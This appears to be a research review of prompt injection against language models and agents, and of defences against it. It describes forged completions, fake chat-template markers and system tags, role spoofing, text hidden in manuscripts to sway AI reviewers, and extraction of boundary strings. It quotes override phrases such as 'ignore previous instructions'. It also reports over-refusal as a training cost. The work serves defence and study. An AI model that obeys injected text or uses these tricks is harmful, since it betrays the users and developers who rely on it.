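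One proposed defense trains the agent to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Against agents trained this way, six adaptive attacks each succeeded in less than 10% of cases, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Reasoning about the request is better than checking whether the model returned a particular string, because the user's request stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection. However, the model doing the reasoning has still read the attacker's text. DataSentinel's first results also looked strong, so it would help to have outside attackers test the new method.

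### Telling the model that its task is finished

An attacker can also target the model itself with a forged output. In the attack that *DataSentinel* calls fake completion, the injected text includes a made-up response to the application's task, followed by the attacker's task. For example, a web page might contain what looks like a finished summary of itself and then a new request.

In a normal conversation, an answer in the context means that the model has dealt with the question, so whatever follows is probably something new. But attackers who know this can forge an answer, so the answer shows only that someone wrote it. Edelman and colleagues used an elaborate version of this trick, a forged exchange, against Claude Opus 5. Choi and colleagues used a similar trick with a tool result, by faking the record of a code check. The harness's own list of the messages that the model has produced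 is a better record of what happened.

### Hidden requests for good reviews

A favourable peer review is supposed to show that someone assessed a paper and thought well of it. In June 2025, it emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts for any AI model that a reviewer might use. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, including strengths to emphasise.

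*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) explains that an attacker can hide text from human readers by making it white on a white page, where an AI system can still read it. Anyone in the field knows what a good review looks like, so the attacker doesn't need to know a secret format.

It is less clear that these requests worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one that asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model wrote a positive review but still mentioned negatives. It also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the researchers couldn't attribute the positive review to the injection.

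That result should worry an editor for a different reason. If a model praises a paper with or without a hidden request, the editor can learn little from its praise about either the paper or the attack. The editor would learn more by also running the model on a clean copy and comparing the two reviews, but this tests only for manipulation, not whether the model is a good judge.

### Planted phrases and test strings

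A conference that bans reviewers from having chatbots write their reviews could detect violations by hiding an instruction in each manuscript to include an unusual phrase in the review. If a chatbot follows the instruction, the phrase reveals that the reviewer used one.

In this case, the suspected reviewer wants to avoid the output rather than fake it. The presence of a rare phrase is strong evidence that the reviewer used a model, because few people would write it by chance. Its absence is much weaker evidence that they didn't, since the model may have ignored the instruction or the reviewer may have edited the text. At a large conference, even a rare phrase can lead to false accusations. If one in 10,000 honest reviews contained the phrase by chance, 20,000 honest reviews would produce about two false accusations.

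If everyone knows the phrase, its presence becomes weaker evidence too, because an honest reviewer might quote it when reporting the hidden text. Using a different random phrase for each paper would prevent people from recognising it in advance, but a reviewer who knows about the practice could still look for it in the manuscript.

Published test strings could cause a different problem. Suppose a developer documents a string that always makes its model refuse, so that customers can test how their software handles refusals. Anyone could put that string on a web page to stop the model from summarising the page. A refusal normally suggests that the model or a safety filter found something objectionable, but here it might only mean that the string was somewhere in the context. A safer design would trigger the test through a separate setting in the customer's request, which text on a web page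 can't change.

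## Would keeping the specification secret help?

The evidence suggests that keeping specifications secret would stop few of the attacks now on the open web, and that a determined attacker could often get around the secrecy. A developer could withhold test strings that web pages can use to stop a model from working, along with chat templates, authority rules and output formats. But people use these documents to build software and to hold developers to their promises. Withholding them might still be justified if it stopped many attacks.

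### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. The information theorist Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) illustrates it with a burglar who understands how a lock works but still can't open the door without the key.

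A secret key is easier to protect than a secret mechanism. An encrypted message only has to stay unreadable, but a disguised program has to run while hiding how it works, so skilled people can usually reverse-engineer it. If a key is stolen, its owner can also replace it without redesigning the system.

A chat template is like a lock without a key, because anyone who knows the markers can type them. Pavlovic's example of such a lock is the child-proof lock, which works only because toddlers don't know how to open it. Keeping the template secret would similarly stop only attackers who never learn the markers.

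DVDs are a closer comparison. A player has to decrypt the film, so the key has to be on the disc, and the designers could only hide it somewhere obscure. Programmers eventually reverse-engineered the scheme to play discs on Linux computers. A private system prompt has the same weakness. The model has to read the prompt to follow it, and it also answers strangers, who may be able to get it to reveal the prompt.

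Pavlovic offers a partial defence of obscurity. He assumes that attackers can read a system's code, but points out that they still have to work out an attack, which can be hard even if the finished attack is short and quick to run. He measures this difficulty as the "logical distance" D(S, A) from a system S to an attack A. This is the running time of the fastest program among the shortest ones that turn the code of S into the code of A. S is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack A.

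Pavlovic's extreme example is a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Prompt injection is far easier. A manually written text was enough to beat DataSentinel's detector. Pavlovic's kind of obscurity therefore seems to offer chat models little protection, whether or not their developers publish the template.

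### How much does knowledge help an attacker?

In the AgentDojo experiment on names, knowing the user's and the model's real names added less than two percentage points to the attack success rate, while a wrong name roughly halved it. So secrecy would hurt attackers who guess, but an attacker who is unsure can leave the names out and succeed almost as often.

Templates are a better candidate for secrecy. In the ChatInject tests, forged markers raised the average success rate on AgentDojo from about 5% to 32%, so an attacker who didn't know the template would have succeeded much less often. But those were open-weight models, and users need the template to run such a model properly as a chat assistant.

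A third thing an attacker might know is which defence an application uses. In *FATH*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several defences against a stock attack that combined common tricks and against an attack written with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker tried to make the model return a link, answer an unrelated question or perform a classification, with 100 cases of each. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three tasks.

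| Defence | GPT-3.5, stock attack | GPT-3.5, informed attack | Llama 3, stock attack | Llama 3, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model about injected instructions | 62% | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 8% | 59% | 37% | 36% |
| Marking off the outside text | 56% | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| Showing worked examples | 24% | 54% | 52% | 61% |

On GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, attacks did 30 to 50 points better when the attacker knew the defence. Repeating the user's request looked like good protection until the attacker knew about it. On Llama 3, also long obsolete, knowing the defence made little difference and sometimes seemed to make attacks less effective, perhaps because the researchers wrote only one informed attack for each defence and some of those attacks were clumsy.

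None of these experiments gave the specification to one group of attackers and withheld it from another, so they don't directly measure the effect of publication. They do suggest that a developer has more reason to keep the wording of an application's defences private than to hide general facts about the model, though the developer then has to stop the model from revealing that wording.

### Getting the secret out of the model

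Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that users could get GPT-3 to reveal its hidden instructions. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, report a similar weakness in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Their software placed a pair of boundary strings around outside text. When that text included an instruction to repeat the strings, the model repeated them in all 30 runs. Another text, which contained fake boundaries, led the model to reveal the real ones in 14 of 30 runs. These were short strings rather than whole system prompts, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could extract a long prompt from a current commercial model.

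An attacker who hides text in a web page usually can't see the model's reply, which makes extracting the system prompt harder, but they can often open an account and question the model directly. If every customer gets the same system prompt, one successful extraction lets the attacker write text aimed at all the others. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists leaking system prompts among the aims of injections it found on live websites, and notes that a leaked prompt can help with later attacks.

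### What attackers put on live websites

Most of the injections that companies reported finding on websites in 2026 required no inside knowledge. In April, Google described searching Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month, for stock phrases such as "ignore … instructions". Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A smaller number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude.

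Google didn't find significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. If attackers rarely copy ready-made attacks, it seems unlikely that many study chat templates. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more sophisticated.

Two security companies, Forcepoint and Unit 42, report similar attacks. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint's Sewani, describes ten cases that the company found partly by watching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". One page put its instruction between invented "system override" tags. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the methods for persuading the model were social engineering, such as false claims of authority, and 7.0% used JSON or other syntax. In describing twelve cases, Unit 42 mentions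 an invented tag for an administrator's session but no vendor's message format. The two companies' cases overlap, since both include a page that tells AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

Unit 42 also found a scam page that tried to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve it, but knows of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed reviewer.

Some attackers use published formats unrelated to chat models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. The attackers hid instructions off-screen or in JSON-LD, a public format for describing a web page to machines. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler tested an agent with 26 models, and four made the payment. The site didn't need to imitate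 the user or the developer, because buying the key looked like part of the task.

These reports probably understate the use of forged templates. Google's first filter searched for stock phrases, so it could miss a page with only a forged message in the right format. Public web pages are also a poor guide to targeted attacks through email or private documents, where an attacker has more reason to learn about the victim's system. People do use fake structure when they face working defences, as in most of the sampled entries from the LLMail-Inject competition.

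### A published string on a live site

One of Forcepoint's ten cases may involve a real published string. A comment in a page's code contained fake system tags, a request for a generic refusal, and a long string whose opening words label it an Anthropic refusal trigger. Sewani, however, treats the string as a forged Anthropic internal control.

However, a string with the same opening words does exist. Anthropic's developer documentation page *handle streaming refusals* gives customers a test string that triggers a refusal, so they can check how their software responds. Sewani quotes only the opening of the string on the website, so it is unclear whether the attacker copied the real one in full.

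Frichette, writing on the security site Hacking the Cloud, explains that an attacker who gets the real string into any part of the model's context can force refusals until someone resets the conversation. He also links to a report of malware that used the technique. The site now keeps his page for historical purposes, so the technique may no longer work.

The test string is the best case for secrecy among the live examples, because it is so long that an attacker would have almost no chance of guessing it. But Anthropic published it so that any customer could run the test, and if every customer had it, it wouldn't stay secret for long. Giving each customer a different string would reduce the damage from a leak, and changing the string with every request would reduce it further.

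### FATH's keyed tags

A per-request secret follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the design can be public as long as the attacker doesn't know the current value. FATH, the defence that Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed, uses such secrets to sort the model's answers:

1. For each request, the software creates five tags with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with changing data. Without the key, an outsider can't predict the result.
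2. The software puts the user's instruction inside the first tag and the outside text inside the second.
3. It tells the model to write its reasoning inside the third tag, its answer to the user inside the fourth, and its answer to any other instruction inside the fifth. Worked examples show the model how to do this.
4. Ordinary code extracts the text inside the fourth tag and discards the rest.

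In the tomato page example, the summary would go inside the fourth tag and the marigold recommendation inside the fifth, so the user would never see the recommendation. Many defences instead add an instruction to ignore planted instructions. An attacker can respond by planting an instruction to ignore the defence, which leaves the model with two contradictory instructions. FATH avoids this conflict by letting the model respond to both the user's instruction and the planted one.

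Wang and colleagues tested FATH under two threat models. In one, the attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses five stock attacks. In the other, the attacker knows everything except the tags, which change with each request. The second attacker invents similar tags to create false boundaries and asks the model to put the answer to the planted task in the authorised section.

The results are from 2024 and are now dated. On GPT-3.5, neither the strongest stock attack nor the informed attack succeeded. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the strongest stock attack succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the informed attack succeeded 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the task. On 510 direct-harm cases from InjecAgent, both attacks failed every time on both models.

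The Llama 3 results show how a model can undo the protection of a secret tag. The attacker didn't know the fourth tag, but the software had put it in the prompt, where the model could read it. The model only had to write the attacker's answer in the wrong place to deliver it. The same problem defeated known-answer detection.

The researchers also removed parts of FATH to see which mattered most. When secret tags only marked boundaries and the model had no instruction to sort the answers, the informed attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 in 34% to 56% of cases. With the sorting but no secret tags, it succeeded in 6% to 18%. The sorting therefore reduced the attack's success more than the secrecy did, although only the full version brought the rate to zero.

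The researchers also tested Llama 3 against an attacker who had the model's weights and used an automated search to improve the planted text. This attack succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and never succeeded against FATH. But the test used only one simple planted instruction, and the attacker could not see the tags for the actual request.

FATH also made the answers worse. GPT-3.5 rated them on a ten-point scale, and the average score fell from 7.94 to 6.91 for answers from GPT-3.5 itself and from 8.31 to 6.73 for answers from Llama 3. The researchers suggest this may be because the software removes the reasoning before anyone sees the answer. Developers also have to write new instructions for each application.

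### Polymorphic prompts

A simpler scheme randomises only the boundary around outside text. Zhilong Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) call it polymorphic prompt assembling in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. The software keeps a list of separators, each with an opening and a closing string. For each request, it picks a separator at random, puts the outside text between its two strings, and tells the model not to follow instructions there.

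The aim is to stop an attacker from learning the layout of a fixed prompt by sending many inputs and comparing the replies. Suppose the attacker has the full list of n separators and guesses which one the software will use. The guess is right with probability 1/n, and the researchers assume that a right guess always breaks the defence. It is wrong with probability 1 − 1/n, in which case the attack still works with some probability p. Adding the two routes gives:

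Pr(breach) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)p

With 100 separators and p = 2%, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, or about 3%.

By the same formula, publishing the list raises the probability of a breach by about one percentage point. An attacker without the list has practically no chance of guessing correctly, so keeping it secret leaves the probability at about p, or 2%. Increasing the list to 1,000 separators lowers the risk with a public list to about 2.1%, but no number of separators can bring it below p.

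A low risk per attempt can still add up. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 3% chance each time has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Lowering p therefore takes most of the work. Wang and colleagues started with 100 separators, kept the 20 that best resisted strong attacks, and had a language model write variations on them. After several rounds, they had 84 separators with an average p of at most 5%. Long strings of ordinary keyboard symbols with clear start and end labels worked best, while emoji worked poorly.

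They then tried 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models. Overall, the attacks succeeded just under 2% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and about 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33.4% of the time.

The texts came from existing collections and variations on them, and the researchers left adaptive attacks to future work. The agent's only task was to summarise text. These figures are therefore mainly estimates of p for stock attacks, and provide little evidence about an attacker who studies the list.

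The wording around the separator also had a large effect. With the list unchanged, five ways of explaining the boundary to GPT-3.5 gave success rates from 21% to 95%. The worst wording declared a valid input zone and warned about external commands. The best stated where the user's input was and told the model to ignore any instructions in it. A random boundary doesn't help much if the prompt doesn't make its purpose clear.

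### A new separator for every request

The original list of separators is in a public code repository, and the software reuses each one. If a model reveals a separator in a reply, an attacker can put it in a later text and wait for the software to choose it again. Dorzhiev and Liu remove this risk by generating a new pair of separators for each request.

Their software runs the time, a session identifier and a random value through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length string. It puts 24 characters of the result into the opening string and makes the closing string in the same way. There are 2⁹⁶ possible values, so the 1/n in the formula is practically zero and the chance of a breach is p.

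Some attacks still often succeed when the separators are new. One injection, which combined altered spelling with a sense of urgency, succeeded on Llama 3.3 in 88 of 100 runs with separators from the old list and 38 of 100 with new ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, its success rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance. The success rate of another attack, which split its instruction into pieces, fell from 87% to 13% on Llama, though with only 30 runs for each version.

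Dorzhiev and Liu credit the improvement to unpredictable boundaries, but their data suggest another explanation. The injections were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the separators, and no separator leaked in the runs with altered spelling. The new strings also look different from the old ones, so they may have marked the boundaries more clearly for Llama. Dorzhiev and Liu could have isolated the effect of secrecy by comparing new random strings with one fixed string of the same length and style.

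The generated strings have a small weakness. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone who obtains the three inputs, for example from a log, can reconstruct the separator. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend HMAC for real products. A random string would also work if the software stored it until the request was finished, but anyone who could read that record would learn it.

New separators don't prevent leaks either. Llama repeated the boundary strings on request in every run, whether they came from the list or were new. A leaked string is useless in the next request, which is an improvement. But a secret that authorises something within the current request needs stronger protection, because a model with web access, for example, could send the string to an attacker before the request ends. A filter could check replies for such strings, but Dorzhiev and Liu didn't test one.

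A model can still obey outside text even when the attacker can't forge the boundary around it. The 38% success rate against new separators and the results for FATH's tags without sorting are both examples. In both cases the software marked the outside text correctly, and the attacker didn't need to escape the boundary. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion would predict this.

Random values protect better when ordinary code uses them to identify something. For example, the random identifiers in OpenAI's Atlas browser defeated Choi and colleagues' fake button because someone writing a product review couldn't know the real button's identifier. But the model can see that identifier, so a review that persuaded it to buy the product would work without a fake button.

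## Does training on an instruction hierarchy stop these attacks?

A secret tag can mark where outside text begins and ends, but the model still has to decide whether to obey that text. Developers therefore train models on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. This training works well against attacks that resemble the examples, but less well against attackers who keep trying. It also leaves models vulnerable to role spoofing.

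### The 2024 method

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a stranger's text had as much power over the model as the developer's. They proposed training models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the first training-based response to prompt injection and extends the hierarchy to five levels.

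A model can't simply ignore everything below the system message, or it would be useless. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-level instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules above it, and misaligned if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. A customer of a car dealer's chatbot can ask for answers in Spanish, but can't turn the bot into a gardening adviser. The researchers generated training examples for the two cases in opposite ways:

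- **Context synthesis, for aligned instructions.** A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into pieces. The researchers put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then train the model to answer as if the whole request were in the system message.
- **Context ignorance, for misaligned instructions.** The researchers train the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. If it can't proceed that way, it learns to refuse.

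In some tasks, no instruction in the input text counts as aligned. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The right answer lists the verbs in that instruction. To produce such answers, the researchers temporarily added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard cases where the injection still worked, then trained the model to give the same answers without the extra message.

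For indirect injection, OpenAI's researchers in "The Instruction Hierarchy" trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, and trained the target model to answer as if those instructions weren't there. They assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned. OpenAI's current rules allow exceptions, such as instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long obsolete. They report that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests, which the researchers expected more data to fix.

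### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Two years later, OpenAI released a larger training set. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of training easily goes wrong. A model may fail an example because the task was too hard, and that failure doesn't teach it whom to obey. If another language model grades the answers, the trained model may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. The trained model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees a password.

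Their tasks are therefore very simple. Each has a rule in a high-priority message, a blank for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The rule might require the word "kiwi" or forbid the model from revealing a PIN. The program checks only whether the reply follows the rule, so its result stays valid whatever an attacker writes in the blank.

Guo and colleagues define correct behaviour by starting with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and working down the ranking from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy the i-th source, then:

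Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message bans a word and the user asks for a two-line answer. The model can and should follow both instructions. If the user asks for the banned word instead, the model can't follow both, and it should disregard the user's instruction.

The tasks come in four groups:

- **Single-Constraint** tasks have one rule, such as replying only in valid JSON.
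- **Multi-Constraint** tasks combine two to six rules.
- **Input-Conditioned** tasks ask the model to find something in a message, such as the latest city name, and return it in a strict format.
- **Anti-Overrefusal** tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. A refusal counts as a failure.

A language model wrote the tasks and the checking programs. The researchers tested each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail, then reviewed the results by hand.

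During training, a separate model without safety guardrails fills in the blank with an attack. It tries the attack on the current version of the target, sees whether the reply passed the check, and revises the attack until it ends the process or runs out of tries. The target then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely. The attacker model never changes, but its attacks get harder to resist because it develops them against an improving target. The researchers also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the target's other skills.

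### What improved, and what it cost

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives some of their results. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public prompt injection test | 88% | 91% |
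| TensorTrust, user against developer | 76% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests from IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests from TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

Many of these tests use tasks unlike those in the training set, including some that a simple program can't grade, so the model learned something more general than how to pass the Python checks. OpenAI's internal test is a fixed collection of attacks, so the perfect score on it is limited evidence that the model resists attacks in general. On the public test, the score started much higher and rose only three points.

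The trained model also became more resistant to an attack that inserts a fake system message giving the attacker authority. Hierarchy training can therefore help against some forged authority. But the score measured only whether the model still followed a higher-level rule, and a web page that poses as the user may not make it break any such rule.

A developer who judges such training only by resistance to attacks could choose a model that refuses too many harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left out the Anti-Overrefusal tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with the full training set, chat quality and a separate measure of users' preferred style both fell by about five or six points.

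### Attackers who adapt

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and revise their attempts as they went. For most pairings of model and task type, successful attackers shared a $510 bounty. The participants broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). Adding a second check on the model's output lowered the success rate to 7.1%.

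This is a large improvement, but attackers with enough time and a reason to persist still succeeded on more than a tenth of the tasks. They were attacking simple rules in a chat, so the figure doesn't measure how often someone could hijack an agent through a web page.

Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to reward a version of GPT-5, stripped of its safety guardrails, for getting the frozen model to break the same rules. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed steadily, though the output check slowed the climb. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker trained in a similar way had already beaten DataSentinel's detector in every case. Milad Nasr, the lead author of that paper, also worked on IH-Challenge. Hierarchy training seems to be a stronger defence than that detector, but it too weakens when the attacker can practise against a fixed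 version of the model.

### Current models on IH-Benchmark

*IH-BENCHMARK*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, compares 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In one half, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the other, a tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave. The compliance rate is the share of cases in which the model follows the higher-ranked instruction, weighted so that each type of rule counts equally.

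| Model | User against system | Tool result against user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models did very well, and Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction in five runs. Grok 4.20 was almost as good as Opus at obeying the system message but far worse at resisting instructions in tool results, so a developer can't predict either skill from the other. Closed models averaged 79.3% on tool results and open-weight models 55.5%, although the open-weight Gemma 4 beat several closed models.

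Models were better at protecting private information and refusing unauthorised actions than at protecting the content of their answers. They followed disclosure restrictions in 80.3% of tool-result cases, but kept the user's requested language and format in only 49.8%. When the injected text asked them to misreport what the tool had returned, they resisted in 45.4% of cases. A job applicant who wants a false verdict on a CV would exploit this weakness.

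Formatting that made the injected instruction appear to be outside the tool result lowered average compliance from 75.4% to 69.6%. Injections that acknowledged the real content and then asked the model to pause its original task lowered it to 64.0%. Grok 4.20's compliance instead rose from 50.6% on the plain version to 77.2% on the most elaborate one, perhaps because the extra wording made the attack more obvious.

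Putting a detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised average compliance on tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%, so a developer would have to test the warning on their chosen model before relying on it.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

A low compliance rate doesn't reveal why the model obeyed the wrong instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in models' written reasoning. They distinguish three failures:

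- **Instruction identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that should apply.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but lets the wrong one win.
- **Response realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply breaks it anyway.

Identifying an instruction can be hard because whether text counts as one may depend on the user's task. Suppose an email asks when a company's next product will be released. The question is just information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes an implied instruction if the user wants the assistant to answer new emails. That instruction may conflict with the company's rule against sharing project details.

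The researchers put a rule in the system message and a conflicting request in the last user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. At each length they tested 541 conflicts over style and format and 1,860 over protected information. When a reply broke the rule, a language model given the correct ranking read the reasoning and classified the failure.

Longer conversations generally caused more failures and sometimes changed their type. Without the extra exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked the style and format instructions wrongly, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly overlooked the system's rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to protect information, it had usually reasoned correctly first. In one example of this kind of failure, the system message contained a secret access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model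 reasoned that the code must not appear in the reply, then included it anyway.

Each failure needs different training. More practice with conflicts won't help much if the model has lost track of the rule. The diagnosis is limited because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of what produced its answer.

In a smaller experiment, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user finally asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% after one extra exchange to zero after eight. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right, so it could recognize the conflict but didn't act on it while answering.

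Kariyappa and Suh had each model check its own work. One version looked for conflicts in the input while the model was answering and increased the median response time by 17%. The other reviewed the finished draft and increased it by 48%. Reviewing the draft cut failures on style and format rules by 81% to 99% across three models. The checks helped less against attackers who revised their messages in response to results. On GPT-5.3, the best reduction was 86% for fixed attacks and 45% for adaptive ones.

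### A correct ranking of the wrong speaker

Kariyappa and Suh's second category includes two mistakes that need different remedies. A model may rank web pages above users, or it may rank them correctly but misidentify text from a web page as the user's. Training on conflicts between correctly labelled messages addresses the first mistake. It could make the second more harmful, because an attacker who passes for the user gains more influence when the model gives more weight to the user's messages.

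*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training makes models give more weight to text that software has labelled as privileged. Ordinary training conversations unintentionally strengthen this effect, because the model in them almost always follows the system prompt.

GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2% of instructions in tool results on IH-Benchmark, and 95.0% of those with formatting that imitated a boundary. Yet in the AgentDojo test by Edelman and colleagues, it obeyed a forged user almost as often as a real one. The attacks differed too much for a direct comparison, but a model can evidently score well against one set of injected instructions and still be seriously vulnerable to impersonation.

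### A toy model that moved its weakness

To see how training could produce this pattern, Edelman and colleagues built a very small language model and gave it conversations made of meaningless tokens. User messages and tool results drew their tokens from different distributions, which gave each role a recognizable style. The correct reply depended on which role had just spoken. The model went through three stages of training:

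1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all. The rest had markers made from ordinary tokens, much like chat logs on the web.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine reserved markers and the usual style for its role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained messages in the wrong style, such as a tool result that read like a user's message. The model learned to reply according to the real role.

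After the second stage, the model ignored fake markers but was vulnerable to the wrong style. The third stage reversed this. An attack that combined the two worked almost as well after the adversarial training as before it.

The model's attention patterns suggest why. At first, it identified the role from the content of nearby tokens. Adversarial training made that unreliable, so the model switched to using the latest role name after a marker, whether the marker was real or fake. The last two stages contained no fake markers, so they did not train the model to rely only on reserved tokens.

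A two-layer model is far simpler than a commercial one, so the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3.5-27B, using their "Who Said What" questions. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers, then tested both on attacks they had left out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Ordinary conversations | Misleading content | Imitation of Qwen's own markers | Other fake markers |
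|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on misleading content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Trained on fake markers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Even after training against misleading content, the model was still completely vulnerable to an imitation of its own published markers. This is the strongest evidence that resistance to ordinary injections doesn't necessarily extend to forged messages. However, the test measured whether the model could name the source of a message, not whether it obeyed it.

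The last row is more encouraging, since the training carried over to marker styles the model hadn't seen, including Qwen's own. Each copy trained on only one kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on both would work. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eventually fix this form of role spoofing by adding such examples, but they consider the approach brittle. More examples don't guarantee that the model learns to rely on the reserved token, and a new forgery may exploit whatever the model relies on instead.

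Anthropic supplements training with detection. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) discusses probes that read the model's internal activity and flag injected instructions.

### Steering a model while it runs

The software that builds the prompt already has a record of who sent each message. Training relies on the model to infer the sender, but a developer with access to the model's internals can also use that record directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, which strengthens one passage's influence on the model and weakens another's without retraining.

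As a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of "value" vectors for each token. Its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, later combine these vectors to help predict each new token. V-Steer edits the vectors once, before the reply begins:

1. The software marks two conflicting passages, A from the higher-ranked source and B from the lower-ranked one.
2. The model reads the prompt. For each attention head h, the software calculates φ(h, A) and φ(h, B), which measure how strongly each passage pushes the model towards the first token it is about to write.
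3. It selects the heads where B has too much influence, meaning that φ(h, B) > φ(h, A) + ε, where ε is a small margin.
4. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of A by 1 + γ₊ and those of B by 1 − γ₋. The default settings are γ₊ = 2.5 and γ₋ = 0.75, so A's vectors become 3.5 times as large and B's shrink to a quarter of their size.
5. The model writes its reply from the edited vectors.

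On a benchmark of simple conflicts, such as a system message that requires English and a user who asks for French, V-Steer raised compliance from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Adding a sentence to the system message to stress the rule never raised compliance above 32%. The researchers found that the extra sentence hardly changed which attention heads favoured the user's text.

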